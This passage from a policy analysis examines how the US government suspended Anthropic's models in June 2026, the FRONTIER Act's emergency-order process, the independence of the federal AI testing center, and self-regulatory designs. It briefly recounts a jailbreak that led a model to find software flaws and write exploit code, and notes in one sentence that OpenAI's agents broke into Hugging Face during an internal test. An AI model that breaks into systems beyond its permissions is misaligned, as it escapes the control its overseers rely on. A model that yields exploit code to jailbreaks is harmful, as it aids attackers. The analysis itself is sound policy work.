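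Overlap can also make each agency less careful. Investigating an incident takes scarce technical staff, and an agency can save their time by leaving the work to another agency. This is most tempting when the public would not know which agency to blame for a failure. If the correlation between two agencies' misses is 0.5, and both become so lax that each catches less than about 58% of problems, together they catch fewer problems than a single agency that catches 70%.

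Something similar happened in the United States in 2010, when salmonella in eggs from two Iowa producers made about 1,900 people ill. Agriculture Department staff who graded eggs for size and quality at one of the producers had noticed dirt and mold. But the Food and Drug Administration was responsible for the safety of whole eggs, and it had never inspected the farms. The graders did not alert it and had no duty to do so.

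A law can reduce this problem without removing the overlap between agencies. It can name one agency to lead on each type of incident and let the others investigate if that agency does nothing. It can also require any agency that receives a report to record, within a few days, whether it is taking the case or handing it to a named official at another agency. If the egg graders had been required to do this, the Food and Drug Administration might have inspected the farms before people became ill.

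## Who can order a model stopped

No American frontier AI law authorizes an official to stop a model, but in June 2026 the federal government forced two models offline with a letter about exports. The experts who could judge the danger did most of their visible work after the letter was sent. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this improvised method with an emergency order that has written criteria and deadlines. Under that order, the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that no government expert had tested.

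### From Amazon's warning to an export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying the government knew about Fable's release in advance and did not object.

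Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

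On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, without explaining the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that cutting off everyone's access was the goal.

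About a day had passed since Amazon's call. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests but did not say whether it finished them before sending the letter. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outside specialists agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

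The administration says Anthropic left it no choice. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that officials issued the order reluctantly. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports concern that China might obtain the model's capabilities or copy it. A small gap in a very capable model's safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one. Testing could have shown whether it was, but an official with a day to decide had little time for it.

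### Why export controls were a poor fit

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreign national in the world, including citizens of allied countries.

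It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A pending bill in Congress would give the department power over some kinds of remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt it already has that power. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are based on the assumption that something moves from one country to another, but a hosted model's weights never leave the United States. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

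Export controls were attractive because they were quick and private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The 2018 Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and from the usual kind of court review. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

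### How the restrictions ended

Experts had much more influence over the end of the suspension than over its start. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, said the first changes were not good enough. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

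On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. Agency heads gradually approved the changes, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. Users regained access to Fable the next day, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had prompted the order.

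OpenAI never received an order, but in late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI started with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. After CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI released the model generally on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

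Officials have disagreed about whether the government approved anything. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The ambiguity matters because a company would struggle to appeal a refusal that the government doesn't acknowledge. Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook report that both companies considered the government's moves excessive. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, so neither case produced a rule that the next developer could follow.

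### An emergency order under section 8

In the July bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the process for suspending or restricting a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk" has six steps:

1. A warning reaches the Secretary, for example from the government's own tests or from a licensed verification organization.
2. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security and makes a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.
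3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would be sufficient.
4. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
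5. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

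An order can cover development and internal use as well as public release, or it can bar only certain users or uses. It normally also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

This is a large improvement on the June version. The Secretary would have to tell the developer what was wrong, send Congress a copy of the order within three days, and lift the order once the developer met its conditions or the danger passed.

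### How long a provisional order lasts

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing in time, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, if that comes sooner. If D is the day of the decision, the last day of the order is therefore

L = min(45, D + 7)

The table counts days from the date the developer receives the order. In every row, a final order could replace the provisional one before it lapses.

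| Case | Hearing request | Decision | Order lapses | Time left for a final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | None | None | Day 45 | 35 days |
| Late request, slowest decision | Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| Early request, slowest decision | Day 2 | Day 32 | Day 39 | 7 days |
| Early request, quick decision | Day 2 | Day 20 | Day 27 | 7 days |

A developer should therefore apply within the first week. A request on day 7 guarantees that the provisional order ends by day 44. For requests made on day 8 or later, the earliest guaranteed end is day 45. The Secretary also has a reason to decide on time, because the bill bars a final order while a hearing request is unanswered. A final order issued on day 40 would last until day 130, so the first two orders together could keep a model offline for more than four months.

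A serious weakness of the provisional stage is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to hear certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer would never get an ordinary court ruling on whether it was lawful. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but one order could last 45 days, longer than the 42 days between one developer's releases in the earlier staffing example. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The whole 19-day suspension of Fable could have happened under a provisional order, without published reasons or ordinary court review.

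### Where section 8 lets the Secretary bypass experts

A provisional order requires no technical assessment. A final order requires one only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", and section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who never published a method for testing how well a model resists jailbreaks, for example, would never have to apply one, which gives the department a reason not to publish its testing methods. The bill could remove this incentive by setting a deadline for publishing methods and requiring an assessment for every final order.

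Consulting the Under Secretary adds little protection, because that official needs no technical qualifications and cannot block an order. The hearing may be the strongest technical check, because the developer's engineers would see the evidence and could answer it. But the Secretary may choose a hearing officer to run it, and decides the result.

The definitions could also let a Secretary act on weak evidence. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. The word "present" describes the risk, so a model that creates a risk today of a disaster years from now might qualify. Some supporters of the bill worry instead that the government could act too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps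 early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A broad reading of "imminent" would partly answer that concern, but it would mean using an emergency power for routine supervision.

Anthropic's main argument in June was that other public models could do the same things. It is unclear how well that argument would work under the bill. The relevant part of the definition covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which would favor Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information does not count information that comes from another foundation model. A Secretary could cite that exclusion to argue that help from a rival's model is not publicly available.

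### Closing the other routes

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. Other laws could not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to impose one any other way.

This rule might not have prevented the June order, because it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for acting. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence might benefit, and the government could give that reason again. Officials also remain free to use export controls against dangers too small to count as catastrophic, so, perversely, they could face fewer procedural limits when the danger is smaller.

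Informal pressure would be even harder to stop. The rule covers any action whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model, which might include the request to OpenAI. But the remedy is to sue, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release is unlikely to do so. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that companies would not defy the White House, and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The rule also leaves the president free to direct the Secretary, as Trump did in June.

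The Democratic revision of the bill may change some of this, but the changes Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, incident reports and audits, not emergency orders.

### Withdrawal in Europe and a court deadline in America

Since August 2, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission a standing power to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers legally binding. Such a dialogue resembles the June negotiations, except that it can end in a formal decision that others can read.

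The EU AI Act is vague about what evidence the Commission needs to act against a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model does not include this condition, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. They can sue in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the measure. Article 93 covers a model's availability on the EU market, so it does not clearly let the Commission stop a developer from training a model or using it internally.

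Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would involve a court much sooner. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that Congress give emergency authority only to senior officials in named offices, advised by technical staff. Their order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

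| Route | Who decides | Expert input required beforehand | Court review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | None specified for AI models | Very limited | Until the department lifts it |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Consultation with the Under Secretary | Constitutional claims only, unless a final order follows | Up to 45 days |
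| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary | Consultation, and an assessment if methods exist | If the developer sues | 90 days, renewable |
| ARI's proposal | Senior officials named in law | Advice from technical staff | Government must go to court within 72 hours | 72 hours, or longer while a court decides |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | None specified for withdrawal | If the provider sues | No fixed limit |

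ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in who has to start the court case. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to present its evidence against Fable by the evening of Monday, June 15. It would have needed somebody who could explain under questioning why Amazon's finding mattered when weaker models could do the same thing, even though judges are not AI experts and "substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard in American law. However, three days may be too short to test a model properly, so officials might go to court with poor evidence of a real danger.

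### Should experts have to agree?

None of these arrangements requires a technical body to agree to a suspension. The argument for requiring it is that wrongful suspensions do a lot of damage and experts can prevent some of them. Fable reached hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, and some used it to protect computer systems. A technical official also has less reason than a cabinet member to punish a company that has quarreled with the president. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled it out. Sacks denied any connection, but his denial would have been more convincing if an independent testing body had also signed the order.

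The argument against concurrence is that it also blocks some justified orders. In the earlier example of two agencies whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to agree cut wrongful action against harmless models from 5% to 2.6%. But it also cut justified action against dangerous models from 70% to 59.5%. Let d be the share of models under consideration that really are dangerous, F the cost of stopping a harmless one and M the cost of failing to stop a dangerous one. Concurrence is then worthwhile if

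(1 − d) × 0.024 × F > d × 0.105 × M

If only 1% of the models are dangerous, requiring an expert's concurrence is worthwhile only when a wrongful suspension does more than about 4% as much harm as a missed danger. If 10% are dangerous, a wrongful suspension has to do almost half as much harm. Concurrence therefore makes most sense when many of the warnings officials receive are false alarms. The risk of political misuse strengthens the case for it, because an expert is unlikely to share the Secretary's political reasons for stopping a harmless model.

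The strongest objection is that the formula leaves out delay. If a proper review takes 30 days, as in the earlier staffing example, a dangerous model could stay in use for a month while experts decided. In June, several agencies had to be satisfied before the restrictions ended, which took more than two weeks even with Anthropic engineers in Washington. If imposing the restrictions had taken as long, an emergency power would have been useless.

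Requiring concurrence later can reduce this problem. The Secretary could issue a provisional order alone, but a technical body would have to agree before a final order replaced it. A 30-day review would fit within the 45 days. Lifting an order should not require anyone else's agreement, since the Secretary may already have concluded that the danger is over. In June the government did roughly the reverse, with no known expert sign-off at the start and several approvals at the end.

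Requiring an expert's agreement does little, however, if the expert cannot safely refuse. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers and signed a recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could face similar pressure, because the Secretary who wanted the Under Secretary's signature would also control the Under Secretary's job.

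A written expert opinion may be a better safeguard than a veto. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, overruled the Food and Drug Administration's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The agency's head said publicly that its scientists had found the drug safe and effective for them. In 2013 a federal judge, who could compare the two positions, found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification. Section 8 could allow the same comparison by requiring the Under Secretary and the testing center to write down their advice, and the Secretary to send it to Congress and the court with every order.

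## Independence from political leaders and from the industry

Written advice is of little use if officials can dismiss the expert who would give it or stop the agency from publishing it. In 2026 the White House did both to the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called CAISSI. The administration needed no one's permission because no statute creates the center or protects its director.

### What happened to CAISSI

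The Trump administration had already remade the center once. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Biden-era AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The center kept testing models and regained some standing with the companies and the government.

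In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISI. The White House asked him to resign within days, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director has filled in since then.

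The center also stopped telling the public about its work. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without them. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website by May 21. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on reviewing new models. After President Trump signed the order in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments as well.

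This was partly a dispute over who should test models. A leaked draft of the order assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency, and *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reporting that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. Some officials complained that the final order created a new group to do what the center already did. The center kept testing models internally, but outside researchers could no longer check its methods or use its findings. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center had still not resumed publication in November.

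The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 29 order told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross, one of the two planned supervisors, lost his job the same month.

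### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal personnel office. None of the four made a career in AI research.

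At its first meeting, on October 15, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The reporting committee is to develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the group did not discuss new laws or rules. However, its charter reportedly raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to give such warnings. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. The White House established the Force for 120 days, so it will expire around February 12, 2027, unless Trump extends it.

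Political and industry influence are hard to separate in the Force's study of AI risks. Clayton said the study would be led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. While he was a White House adviser, Sacks had to give up some, but not all, of his firm's AI investments. The firm still had stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. SpaceX now represents Elon Musk's AI business in talks with the Force. Readers of the study will have no easy way to tell whether Sacks judged the risks fairly.

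### The argument for being close to the president

Some people who welcome CAISSI's move toward the White House told the Associated Press that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience supports this view. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce started with £100 million and recruited well-known researchers within months.

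CAISI's experience also supports the argument. The center was several levels below the cabinet, and officials closer to Trump decided what it could publish. Its distance from the White House therefore weakened it without making it independent. An agency that has access to the president may at least be able to object to such decisions.

The experts' closeness to the president becomes a problem when they find something the president doesn't want to hear. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or play down the center's findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders cannot check while the findings are secret. The British taskforce published progress reports while its chair answered to the prime minister, so a body close to a political leader can still report publicly. A law could let CAISSI's director brief the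 president and also require the center to publish its results on a fixed schedule, with narrow exceptions for secrets. H.R. 9363 permits the director to publish some evaluations but does not require it, so the director could still be ordered not to publish them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by giving their leaders fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without alleging any such cause, and she sued. Thomas explains that after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Court had suggested in an earlier order that the Federal Reserve was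 a special case, but nobody is proposing that it oversee frontier models.

At most federal agencies, a fixed term now limits how long an official can serve but doesn't protect them from being dismissed sooner. The kind of bipartisan commission ControlAI proposes could still bring together people with different views, but the president could dismiss members who disagreed with him.

The ruling also makes it easier for companies to influence a regulator. To capture an independent commission, a company had to win over several members with staggered terms, which might take years. Now it may only have to persuade the president. In May, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he postponed signing the executive order on testing, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites. The same people could also call him about a regulator's decision.

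The Supreme Court has long treated lower-ranking officials differently from agency heads, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it described an exception for "inferior officers" with limited duties and no policymaking power. If that exception survives, Congress could probably still protect the director of a testing institute, who only evaluates models, from removal more easily than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would write rules. This is an argument for keeping testing separate from rulemaking, even though combining them saves effort.

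Congress can also require the president to explain a dismissal, but such a rule is weak. The law requires a president to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

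State legislatures have more freedom, because the ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. New York could give the head of its frontier AI office a fixed term and protection from dismissal, subject to its own constitution, but it has not done so.

### A private regulator under government supervision

If the president can dismiss any federal regulator, one response is to put the experts outside the government. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government supervisor. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

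Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in a policy paper in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a "Frontier AI Standards Body". *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Days after Hassabis's proposal, Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that Wiles was reviewing it.

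| | Hassabis's plan | Bessent's plan | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Federal government | SEC | A new agency built from CAISSI's testing staff, inside the Commerce Department |
| Funding | Industry | Not disclosed | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Governing board | Independent technical experts | Not disclosed | A majority of independent governors, plus governors whom developers elect |
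| Compulsory? | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Not disclosed | Yes, by statute |

The plans had unusually wide support in July. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all praised Hassabis's version. The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but the effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Musk had changed his position by then. He, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang separately told Trump that they worried about who would sit on the body and feared it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it, according to Hindustan Times.

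Political donations do not explain this result well. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to Trump and affiliated organizations, and OpenAI's chief executive had praised the plan, yet it failed. Huang had donated to the new White House ballroom, and Meta had made a similar pledge. The companies disagreed, and the president could stop the plan by doing nothing.

### The accord that came instead

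On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord does not ask Congress to make these promises law now, only perhaps "over time". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

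The White House has since added deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but each company still chooses its own auditor, and no shared body decides whether the controls are good enough.

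The FTC might be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because a company that breaks a public promise to consumers can be guilty of a deceptive practice. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to work with those companies. Since *Slaughter*, the president can replace him at any time.

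The accord also lacks the antitrust protection that an SRO created by statute would have. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, but competitors that coordinate can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety work. Until then, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that exempts the companies from antitrust liability.

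### How Thomas's board would work

Thomas argues that an SRO's independence has to come from its board. Independent governors, who could have no material business relationship with a member company, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Governors' terms would be staggered and longer than four years, so they could not all expire during one presidential term. Only the board could remove its members.

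A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor. The candidate would then need approval from majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the candidate but would not have to confirm them. Thomas wants people with good judgment and experience of adversarial oversight, closer to an activist investor than to an eminent academic. The technical staff would supply most of the scientific expertise, and top engineers would earn about $1 million a year, more than three times the maximum salary in the two federal bills that provide special pay.

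Approval by both groups should keep out extremists, but it also lets either group block a candidate. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors. On a board with that split, a new independent governor would need at least six of the ten industry votes, so five industry governors could block every candidate. If three independent seats stayed empty, industry would have a majority of 10 to 9. The supervisor could cause the same problem by vetoing one candidate after another. Letting independent governors stay until their successors take office would remove most of this danger.

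Electing industry governors has a similar weakness because there are so few frontier AI companies. FINRA has thousands of members, which are unlikely to vote as a single group. But if only five developers vote and each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, three companies that cooperate can win every industry seat. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk therefore had a reasonable objection, whatever their other motives. Thomas prefers elections over giving each company a seat but does not specify a voting method. A proportional system would give the other two developers some representation.

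The board would control the SRO's staff, but the supervisor would have to approve the SRO's rules because courts do not allow a private body to make binding law without government approval. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing authority because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks. Thomas therefore gives the supervisor power to edit the SRO's rules and to write its own if the SRO fails to act. Since the president can now dismiss the head of any likely supervisor, the design protects the people who draft the rules from political interference much better than it protects the rules. Thomas would limit that interference by requiring public comment, stated reasons and court review whenever the supervisor intervened.

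The government would not appoint the board, which matters for its independence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is also a private nonprofit under a government supervisor, the SEC, but the SEC appoints its members. In July 2025 its chair, Erica Williams, left after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign. A supervisor with only a veto could not force out a sitting governor this way.

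### Industry money, access and secrets

Nguyen and colleagues, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, think that an SRO could work but that the plans left the hardest decisions open. Their concern about money comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate securities that the banks were selling, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority of public governors is enough protection, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

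One proposed remedy is to divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. For example, the research institute RAND could handle national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, could handle civil rights.

Thomas's design avoids the worst feature of credit ratings, which is that a bank could take its business to a more generous agency, because a frontier developer could not choose another SRO. Congress would also set upper and lower limits on the levy, so companies could not punish the SRO by cutting its budget. But the levy spreads the cost less widely than it seems to, because Google, which supplies computing power, also builds frontier models, and Amazon, another supplier, has invested heavily in Anthropic.

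Money from outside the industry is hard to find as well. Congress has given CAISI little funding, and some of the biggest private donors to AI safety work, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A compulsory industry levy with fixed limits may be the best available way to fund testing. The proposal to keep industry money out of standard-setting is still worth adopting, since writing standards costs far less than running tests.

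Nguyen and colleagues also warn that evaluators today see only what companies let them see, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The paper's proposal would make companies commit money and access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would cover unreleased internal systems.

Thomas's SRO would meet this objection once Congress makes membership compulsory, because developers would have to pass safety evaluations even for models they used only internally. Hassabis's plan would not fully meet it, because participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release, so a company could keep a model in its laboratory without submitting it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which suggests that review before release would often come too late.

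Secrecy is the hardest problem for an SRO to solve. Unlike FINRA's examiners, AI evaluators might discover new ways to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for foreign spies. If the government tried to control all this information, the SRO could become a branch of the intelligence services, but if the government stayed uninvolved, there might be nobody testing for the most serious threats.

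Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group of intelligence officials with security clearances help evaluators improve their tests, but not write the tests themselves. The SRO would publish its ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues want these levels of disclosure settled before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more over time. Officials stopped CAISSI's public reports during what was supposed to be a period of implementation, which supports this concern.

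A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could publish the capabilities that lead to a review without revealing its tests. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have for decades listed the encryption strengths that need a license, while the government has kept its methods of assessment secret.

Thomas says much less about classified information than about the board, which leaves a gap. A president who could not dismiss the SRO's governors might still stop its staff from doing classified work, because the executive branch decides who gets a security clearance and courts rarely interfere. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he had quarreled with. Congress could require written reasons and an appeal before anyone withdrew an evaluator's clearance, though a court might hesitate to enforce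 this.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest warning about private oversight comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check and approve designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. This arrangement had worked tolerably for decades when it was used for much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX.

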